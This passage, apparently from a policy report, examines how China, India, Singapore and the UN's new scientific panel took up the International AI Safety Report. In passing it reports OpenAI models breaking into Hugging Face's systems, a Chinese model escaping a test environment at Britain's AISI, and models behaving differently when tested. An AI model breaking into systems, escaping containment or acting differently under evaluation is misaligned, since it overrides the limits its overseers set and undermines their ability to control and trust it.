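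State media focused on the UN. Three days after the 2026 edition came out, China Daily published Li's *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (2026). Zeng was not one of the two. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported the panel's warning that once the evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on it", which is one half of the evidence dilemma. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and when the state broadcaster CCTV quoted him on loss of control in September, it introduced him by his UN post. Chinese audiences could therefore hear much of Bengio's thinking without learning that the International AI Safety Report existed.

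Academics discussed the report. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a summary for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and Yuan (2026) asked whether the world had become safer since the previous edition. There is no known comparable comment from a Chinese minister or ministry.

In March 2026, Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts on the outline of a separate study of frontier AI risks and how to govern them, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), the Chinese-hosted organisation that will publish the study. Its subject overlaps heavily with that of the International AI Safety Report, which he advises on.

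### Loss of control in the official documents

The government gave its first detailed warning in September 2024, four months before the 2025 edition, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's cybersecurity standards committee released the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which published a longer version 2.0 a year later. Neither version is a law. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. They found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual focus on information content.

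This table's descriptions of the two frameworks and the 2026 guidelines on AI agents come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Document | What might happen | How likely | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, both editions | AI acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Experts range from "implausible" to "likely"; in late 2025, systems still lacked the necessary capabilities | Summarises methods; recommends no policy |
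| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control | Cannot be ruled out | General safety guidance |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Much the same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A future possibility | A new principle: "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | A present security risk | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misbehaviour; users keep the final decision |
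| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | AI develops goals at odds with human expectations and threatens human survival | Models already show signs of escaping constraints | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The frameworks and the report raise the same concern but describe it in largely different ways. The report's definition does not include self-awareness, and a machine that competes with humans for control is closer to Zeng's description of superintelligence than to Bengio's cautious summary. The frameworks' phrase "cannot be ruled out" is compatible with the report's findings, but the Chinese drafters left out the disagreement among experts.

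The guidelines on agents are more practical because they deal with software that people already use, and a company can follow them without taking a view on human extinction. They came out two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the break-in can't have prompted them.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". China had already called on developers to keep AI under human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, before governments had commissioned Bengio's report.

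Loss of control is much less prominent in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the same conference in July 2025. The plan is mainly about cooperation, infrastructure and wider access to AI. It does call for risk assessment and testing, and it supports the UN's scientific panel.

China may later pass binding AI law. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November, the economic planning agency said the country would legislate faster and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). These are announcements, and it is too early to tell what duties a Chinese law would place on frontier developers.

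### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

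*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". Qing also did not call for anyone to slow down.

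The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing gave more space to deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the venture capital. Qing suggested that governments begin by cooperating on "low-sensitivity" matters such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and address a threat to human survival only after these projects had built some trust.

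Qing listed the international bodies working on AI, among them the UN, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but not the International AI Safety Report. The omission is striking because Qing complained that geopolitical rivalry makes "joint risk assessment" hard to advance, and the report is a joint risk assessment in which China had by then taken part for three years. Qing also attacked countries that bypass the UN to form small clubs without the global South. The report may have looked like the product of such a club because it began at an invitation-only British summit, even though Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria are on its panel.

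*Qiushi*'s website had published a livelier commentary in July, just after the Hugging Face incident. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), called loss of control a real risk and cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had put its probability at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk. Zhong also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The report would have been a better source than any of the three for the range of expert opinion. Zhong drew the political conclusion that the incident proved the United States pays too little attention to safety.

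That argument is convenient for Beijing but incomplete. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment at Britain's AISI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which reviewed the 2025 edition, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". When Anthropic called for slower development in September, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Eight months earlier, the People's Daily had printed Zeng's milder version of the same idea.

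### CnAISDA

China had no counterpart to the British and American safety institutes until February 2025, and it was not a founding member of their international network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the government appeared to have put forward a counterpart just before the Paris summit. The new body's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its Chinese name, roughly "China AI development and safety research network", describes it better, because CnAISDA links existing institutions rather than being a laboratory itself.

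A Chinese association, which MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) calls "semi-governmental", introduced itself on 11 February at an official side event and presented a six-point initiative on international cooperation. The event's theme, "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", suited the French agenda well. At another side event the day before, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitics, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The government delegation, led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

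CnAISDA's best-documented work since then has also been meeting foreign counterparts, as it did at the World AI Conference that summer, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* It gives foreign institutes a contact in China. Nothing suggests that CnAISDA can test unreleased models, as AISI and CAISI do. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected it to face substantial challenges at home and geopolitical tension abroad.

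### Where the ideas came from

The case that the report informed Chinese policy depends on access and timing. Zeng was on the panel and on a national committee. The first framework came four months after the interim report. The second, which had a sharper passage on loss of control, came eight months after the 2025 edition. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 also saw governments' views of AI risks converging, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. But they were speaking about international forums in general, not about any Chinese text.

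No citation, draft or official's recollection connects the report to a Chinese rule. In the introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the standards committee TC260 said it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. China Daily quoted a commentator on how version 2.0 matched international norms, but his examples were "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", neither of which is a finding of the report.

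There is better evidence that Chinese scientists brought these ideas to policymakers themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes Zeng's 2023 warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2023, the month before Bletchley, Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, and its concerns include loss of control. In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao, Zhang and their Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan co-wrote with Bengio and Hinton. All of this except the later meetings came before the first framework.

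These scientists are also listened to in China. Xue heads the Tsinghua institute that helped to organise CnAISDA's event in Paris, and Yao chairs the institute's academic committee. The internet regulator's website carried a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that version 2.0 of the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, as China Daily (2025) reported.

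Even so, nobody has published an account of who wrote the passage on loss of control or what they had read. The scientists' channels also overlapped with Bengio's. He helped found the dialogues and write the *Science* article, then took on Yao and Zhang as advisers. The report and the Chinese frameworks probably resemble each other because some of the same people had been making the argument in both places since 2023.

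### Why China stayed on the list

China has not explained why it backs the report, but doing so requires little of it and commits it to nothing. Backing the report also lets China appear cooperative in a project that the United States has left. This fits Zhong's attack on American policy and Xi's effort to present China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

The American absence can't be China's original reason for supporting the report, because both countries were on the panel for the 2025 edition. At most, the US refusal made staying more attractive. If Beijing wanted diplomatic credit for its support, it did surprisingly little to get it, since officials and state media hardly mentioned the report.

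China put its effort into bodies where it has more influence. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Xi Jinping also dealt directly with Washington. He met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese account is short and adds few details.

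## India, Singapore and the New Delhi summit of February 2026

China and the United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The 2026 edition of the report had come out on 3 February, with a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT. In it, he called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature" and wrote that India had "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". In another foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, promised that the summit would showcase the report.

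### The programme and the declaration

The report had a better place in the programme than it had in Paris. On 20 February, the last day of the summit, Bengio discussed it for an hour with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of AISI, Adam Beaumont. But the declaration is dated 19 February, so the session came too late to affect it.

The declaration's text had been more or less settled for some time. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) contains a revised draft of 10 February, which already has the final wording on security and does not mention the report. As in Paris, the report's new edition was only days old, but governments had already seen drafts of it.

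The final version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), has seven sections, on subjects such as access to computing power, skills and energy use. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories endorse industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This was the obvious place to name the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned to deepen their understanding, but the declaration does not mention it.

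| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the report | Events outside the main venue | An hour-long session on the last day |
| Named in the declaration | No | No |
| Safety in the declaration | Three sentences; "risks" appears once | A section on security; neither "safety" nor "risk" appears |
| Signatories | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
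| Countries on the report's panel that signed | 24 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both refused | Both signed |

Counts of the declaration's signatories vary, presumably because some governments signed late. The day after the summit, the public broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The embassy's list has 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* has 91. Of the countries that backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

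Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed the New Delhi statement, which they could do because it commits them to almost nothing. India got many more signatures than France had in Paris, with a statement that contains even less about risks.

### What the American delegation said

The United States still had a Commerce Department lawyer on Bengio's panel in July 2025, but it had declined to back the 2026 edition. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, did not mention the report in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but doubted that the change was "much more than cosmetic". He complained that too many international forums, such as the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, kept up a "general atmosphere of fear".

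Kratsios mainly argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects companies that are already large and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had made the first point in Paris. The second suited an audience in New Delhi, and figures in the 2026 edition lend it some support. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues put the rate across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America at probably below 10%. They don't blame safety rules for this, and Kratsios himself named two other barriers in developing countries, a lack of money and a lack of technical skills.

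He also conceded that Americans were slow to adopt AI partly because they didn't trust it, and that earning their trust would require policies to protect the public. He then announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. Agents were also Bengio's main worry that week.

Kratsios advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and the United States then endorsed a non-binding declaration. The text may have suited the US government because it refers to national sovereignty and leaves out safety, but there is no evidence that American officials asked for either.

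### Aircraft, sofas and AI

Four of the five people on stage on 20 February had worked on the report or ran a body that had. They were Bengio, Beaumont and two senior advisers to the report: Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Lee Tiedrich, the moderator. The fifth, Teo, took part only as a user of the report.

When asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to AI agents. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he explained that chatbot users normally read an answer before acting on it. An agent may work for hours or days with the user's passwords and internet access, so people oversee less of what it does. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and he found the early signs "a bit concerning". Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

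Teo explained Singapore's interest in safety by comparing AI with aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it can't run a busy airport without caring how other countries build aircraft, how airlines maintain them and how controllers manage traffic. Likewise, a country that wants its people to use foreign AI has to care how safe that AI is.

The comparison with aviation shows why a small state would value an international assessment. Singapore depends on models it doesn't build, and the report gives it a summary of the evidence for very little money. But while an aviation authority can keep an unsafe aircraft out of its airspace, nobody can keep out an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Crash investigators also usually publish what they learn, whereas most reports of AI incidents are still confidential where they exist at all.

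Her second comparison was between buying AI and buying a sofa. IKEA tests its sofas, perhaps by having one jumped on 25,000 times, so that parents don't have to. She thought it equally unreasonable to expect users of AI to check its safety themselves, and wanted governments to work out which requirements should be compulsory and where insurance might give developers the right incentives. Unlike sofas, however, AI models increasingly behave differently during tests, according to the 2026 edition, so a certificate for an AI product would be less reliable than IKEA's.

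Teo warned that badly aimed rules could give a "false promise" to citizens, who would believe the government had protected them when it hadn't. She favoured using imperfect tests now, admitting their shortcomings and paying for research into better ones.

She also said that almost every policymaker she met in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was upset about AI-generated images that harm people, and that many would soon be worried about cyberattacks. If the discussion moved too far from such problems, she said, it would feel theoretical and she would lose her colleagues' attention. This suggests that governments in the region will make most use of the report's findings on established harms. Nelson wanted a wide view for a different reason. She thought that harms such as manipulation, job losses and dependence on AI add up and could together damage democracy, even if no single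 one was catastrophic.

### Policy options between science and law

Towards the end of the session, Bengio said that a step was missing between the report and political decisions. He wanted scientists, economists and social scientists to set out reasonable options for governments, including doing nothing, with the consequences they would expect from each. The experts wouldn't recommend any of the options, because politicians have to weigh competing values and interests. He didn't say which body should produce the options, although Digital Watch's summary describes them as an addition to the report.

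There is a good case for having the experts set out policy options and their likely consequences. A minister who reads that safety tests have become less reliable still has to decide how to respond. Governments could require outside testing, monitor models more closely after release or wait for better tests, but few have staff who can compare the likely results. If the experts had to describe the consequences of doing nothing, ministers could no longer treat waiting as the choice that needs no evidence. Readers also already treat the report's findings as advice. European campaigners and the IISD both wrote that it "recommends" measures, and a list of options would give them something more accurate to cite.

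Bengio had himself given the main reason to object a few minutes earlier, when he said that scientists should only put in writing what they are "totally sure about", especially when policymakers will rely on it. Hardly anyone can be sure what a law on frontier AI will achieve. When he spoke, California's SB 53 had been in force for seven weeks, and the EU could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Including forecasts about such laws would therefore mean accepting a lower standard of proof for them than for the rest of the report.

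Choosing which options to list is also political, even if nobody recommends one. A pause in development, for example, would look more reasonable if the list included it than if the list left it out. Governments and companies would therefore argue much harder over the list than they do over a summary of test results. The United States had just refused to back an edition without recommendations, and a list that included licensing might drive away other countries.

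Nelson's remarks give another reason to doubt that a list of options would help much, since governments may lack the will to act. She praised the writers for stopping at what they knew, and pointed out that they already end their sections with some implications for policymakers. "I think we all know what needs to be done," she said, and she hoped the report would give politicians "stronger political spines".

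The proposal would work best as a separate document with separate authors. Governments could then disagree about the options without withdrawing their support for the science. The summit produced some evidence of what they would accept, as twenty-two countries endorsed a guidance note that lists the issues a national AI policy should cover without telling them what to decide. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the working group that wrote the note, said in an interview for the think tank Carnegie India that almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive version (Singh and Ravindran, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, 2026).

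### India: adoption first

Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is India's nominee to the report's panel. In July 2025, the electronics ministry made him chairman of the committee that wrote the country's guidelines on AI. Those guidelines were therefore where the report would have been most likely to influence Indian policy.

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does not mention the International AI Safety Report in its text or its 51 endnotes. This omission means more than the one in America's AI Action Plan, because the Indian committee cited foreign research freely, including a survey of AI researchers, and named both the American and the Chinese action plans.

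The committee's list of risks, which overlaps with the report's, includes malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. But the endnote credits a Carnegie India paper published in November 2024, two months before the 2025 edition, and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote that paper, sat on the committee. For loss of control, the committee cited a RAND study on preparing for emergencies. It also used "systemic risks" differently from the report, to mean disruption to the supply of AI caused by things like market concentration and geopolitical instability. Ravindran may have passed on what he learned from Bengio's drafts, but the committee had other sources for everything on the list.

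The committee took loss of control seriously but did not dwell on it. It wanted people to be able to review and override AI at critical points, with audit trails and regular testing in important sectors. It suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for a person to follow, as in high-speed share trading. These precautions are sensible for companies that use AI in banks or power grids, but they would do little about a model that escapes from its developer's test environment in another country.

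One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee qualified it: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." On 15 February, the eve of the summit, the government's press office shortened this in its key takeaways, saying that the guidelines put innovation over restraint (PIB, 2026).

India's answer to the evidence dilemma is mostly to wait while collecting evidence. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It told regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and to avoid licences unless necessary. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties, and said that some voluntary measures could become compulsory later. This approach suits harms that start small and become visible, such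 as fraud. It is weaker against a rare disaster, because there might be no earlier incidents in the database to warn of it.

Ravindran defended this order of priorities in an interview in June 2026. He thought it wrong to begin the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" in countries where AI could bring basic health care and education to people who have neither. His point about priorities is fair, but the number isn't from the report. He also denied that the summit had neglected safety and estimated that more than 60% of its events dealt with the subject, though according to the interview's automatic transcript he was counting sessions on access and cross-border collaboration as well.

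His working group's other product was the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and good practice for countries with few resources. It addresses a gap, since developers have built few tests for Indian or African conditions. But governments did not commit enough money to develop new material, so for now it will gather existing material. He also mentioned commitments by AI companies to publish data on how people use their models, though two companies declined to sign.

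Asked which work on AI safety everyone should read, Ravindran named the International AI Safety Report, "particularly the previous version". He said he disagreed with many things in the current one but gave no reasons. Its narrower scope may be one of them. Bengio's team had cut some of the subjects that a country in India's position cared about most, including bias, which the Indian committee listed second, and market concentration. Vaishnaw's foreword nevertheless lists the concentration of power among the edition's subjects.

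India backed the report, introduced it and gave it a session, but its officials relied on other sources to make policy. India's use of the report was therefore symbolic, though the report may also have had a conceptual influence through one well-placed professor.

### Singapore: from the report to a research agenda

Singapore is the clearest example of a small state using the report directly. On 26 April 2025, three months after the 2025 edition came out, it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They based their discussion on a draft of research proposals drawn from existing work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the International AI Safety Report first among those sources, followed by about a dozen others, including research agendas from AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

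Bengio's team had described what scientists knew and where the gaps were, and the participants in Singapore turned those gaps into a list of research to be done in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. Unlike the report, whose own rules forbid recommendations, the list makes them, but only about research, which governments can agree on even when they disagree about regulation.

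Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026 with contributors from 13 countries. The result, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which they describe as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. They made three main changes:

- They added a fourth area, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.
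- They gave more weight to openly released models, which they put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to tests that still work when a model recognises them.
- They wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

They also sorted the research by policy area, from child safety to biological weapons, so that officials could see what to fund. They judged, for instance, that the science on child safety was fairly mature and the real obstacle was getting companies to adopt it. The sorting comes close to the missing step Bengio had described in New Delhi, although it covers only research. They also went further than the report could, writing that better methods would not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers.

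The contributors included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from the testing institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea and from the EU's AI Office also took part. So did Abhishek Aggarwal, an official at India's electronics ministry who had been on the committee that wrote the Indian guidelines. Nobody from an American government agency is listed.

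Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Denise Wong, the IMDA official who represented Singapore on Bengio's panel, is among the contributors. But the same scientists produced much of both documents. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and two of the three lead writers had worked on the 2026 edition. Singapore made a real contribution by giving these scientists a place to take their findings further, but this is not a case of a government independently reaching the same view.

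The agenda's link to public funding is weaker. Teo said that Singapore's national plan for AI research had set aside funds for "responsible AI" and that the government was developing testing tools. She gave no amounts and did not say that the funding or the tools followed the agenda agreed in 2025, and the plan could easily have included responsible AI without it.

In New Delhi she also described a 2025 law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. She brought it up because Bengio had just spoken about such images, which the report also covers, but she did not say the law was drafted with the report in mind. The anger she described among constituents better explains the law. No Singaporean law is known to cite the report, so the research agenda is its only known direct use there.

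### The next summits

The summits created the report, set its deadlines and gave ministers occasions to praise it, but they have not given it a fixed place on their agendas.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026), a review for the Oxford Martin School published in July, traces this kind of problem to how the summits work. Each host chooses the agenda, the structures are informal, and the secretariat is improvised each time. Attendance has grown and hosts are lined up until 2028, but in the reviewers' view the series has had limited lasting effect on policy. They propose a more durable secretariat, an agenda that successive hosts coordinate, two tracks of participation, and technical meetings so that large public events don't crowd out work on frontier AI. Bengio and several people who worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report helped write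 the review, so they have an interest in a summit that makes more room for the report.

The proposals would probably still help the report. Officials at a technical meeting would have time to go through its findings, unlike ministers at a five-day fair. A lasting secretariat might also give the report the international home the UK has sought for it since January 2025.

The difficulty with a smaller technical track is who would take part. Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Ravindran hopes it will keep the focus on the global South, which he thinks the early summits lacked, and commit more money to carrying out what governments agree. If the countries that build frontier models dominated the technical track, that would confirm his complaint and the Chinese complaint about small clubs. Singapore's meetings are a more promising model because they brought American and Chinese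 developers together with officials from India and elsewhere, and no government had to sign the result.

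## The United Nations: a second scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members must report every year to a meeting open to all 193 member states, whereas the AI summits never gave the International AI Safety Report a fixed place on their agendas. Bengio, who also leads the report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

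### From the Global Digital Compact to the panel

Governments first committed to a UN panel in September 2024, in an agreement on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact. This was four months after the interim version of the International AI Safety Report was published and four months before the first full edition. The Paris statement of February 2025 repeated the commitment. Negotiating the details in New York took several more months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and the UN General Assembly approved them on 26 August in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

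The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) later wrote that the world needed another assessment because existing efforts were "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The criticism about geography applies to the International AI Safety Report, since most governments have never had a nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel. The criticism about continuity is weaker, because Bengio's team had been publishing regularly since May 2024.

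The Assembly adopted the August resolution without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were therefore willing to oppose a text alone that day, but they did not call for a vote on the AI panel.

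### The vote on the members

In February 2026, the General Assembly had only to appoint the panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation. The United Nations record shows 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

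Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". The bloc wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules for AI.

The United States objected to the existence of the panel rather than to its candidates. Michael Kratsios gave the broader reason in New Delhi the same month, when he rejected global governance of AI. The vote came nine days after the 2026 edition appeared without American backing. The change in the American position since August fits the same retreat from international bodies.

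### How the two bodies differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agreement at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Scope | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI; only "emerging risks" in the 2026 edition | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Choice of people | Bengio appoints the writers; governments nominate his advisers | The Secretary-General recommends the members; the Assembly appoints them for three years |
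| Final wording | Bengio decides | Members agree by "broad consensus" |
| Audience | The AI summits | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Secretariat | Britain's AISI, with staff at Mila | The UN's technology office |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The way the UN appoints members protects its panel from the kind of withdrawal that affected the International AI Safety Report, when the United States declined to be listed in the 2026 edition. The US government could not keep Americans off the UN panel, because members serve in their personal capacity and a majority of voting states can appoint them. Two of the 40 members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are listed under the United States, and their terms run until February 2029, a month after the current presidential term ends.

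The UN panel also draws on more of the world. Its members come from 37 countries, 16 of which, including Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, never had a nominee of their own on Bengio's advisory panel. *Qiushi* had complained that bodies outside the UN were small clubs, and that complaint is harder to make about the UN panel.

Universal membership has drawbacks. The Assembly barred the panel from military matters, so the panel considers the misuse of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate wherever armed forces are involved. The need for consensus among 40 people also favours cautious wording. At the launch, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said that members had built "toward the center", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The International AI Safety Report can describe both ends of a disagreement,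 as it did on loss of control, while the UN panel's section on the subject gives no range of opinion.

Some critics doubt the panel's independence. A Tech Policy Press article listed by Tanner and colleagues is titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to them on substance. But the rapporteurs came from UN agencies, some of which have their own AI programmes, and the panel depends on donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for work that the secretariat says could not have gone ahead without them.

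### What the UN panel took from the report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The panel cited the International AI Safety Report in eight places, and three of its 386 references are to that report: the 2026 edition, listed twice, and the first key update of October 2025. It cited the report on several points, including developers' control of the evidence about their own models' safety, the difficulty of preventing misuse of open models, and the weakness of existing governance measures.

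The panel's members never named the International AI Safety Report in the text, so a minister who skips the references won't learn that it exists. One obvious place to mention it was their list of where governments, scientists and developers already discuss AI. The list includes all four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, the network of AI safety institutes and several standards bodies, but not the report, even though the Bletchley summit commissioned it.

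The evidence dilemma is the clearest example of an idea the UN panel took from the International AI Safety Report. In its governance chapter, the panel cited the report's 2026 edition and wrote that policymakers must either decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or wait until it may be too late. The panel's executive summary repeats the term without a citation.

The UN panel's version of the dilemma is more one-sided than the original. It keeps the point that evidence is lacking but drops the warning about what early action can do, and its executive summary includes only the danger of waiting. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres drew the conclusion at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait." That may well be the right advice, but a government that feared bad rules would find less support for its position in the UN's version than in the original.

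The panel's assessment, published halfway between editions of the International AI Safety Report, also updated the evidence, which is useful in a field that moves this fast. Unlike the 2026 edition, it could describe what Claude Mythos had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after adopting advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

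Both co-chairs insisted at the launch that they made no recommendations. A journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, and Bengio replied that policy advice would make the panel's work "very politicized". Ressa said its restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". But the members wrote in the report that AI agents represent a change that "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They also described a platform based at the UN as a promising place for governments and developers to talk, a finding that favors the organization the panel belongs to.

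### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments had their first chance to respond on 6 and 7 July, when the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Guterres asked them for a global system of AI governance, a pledge on child safety, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030.

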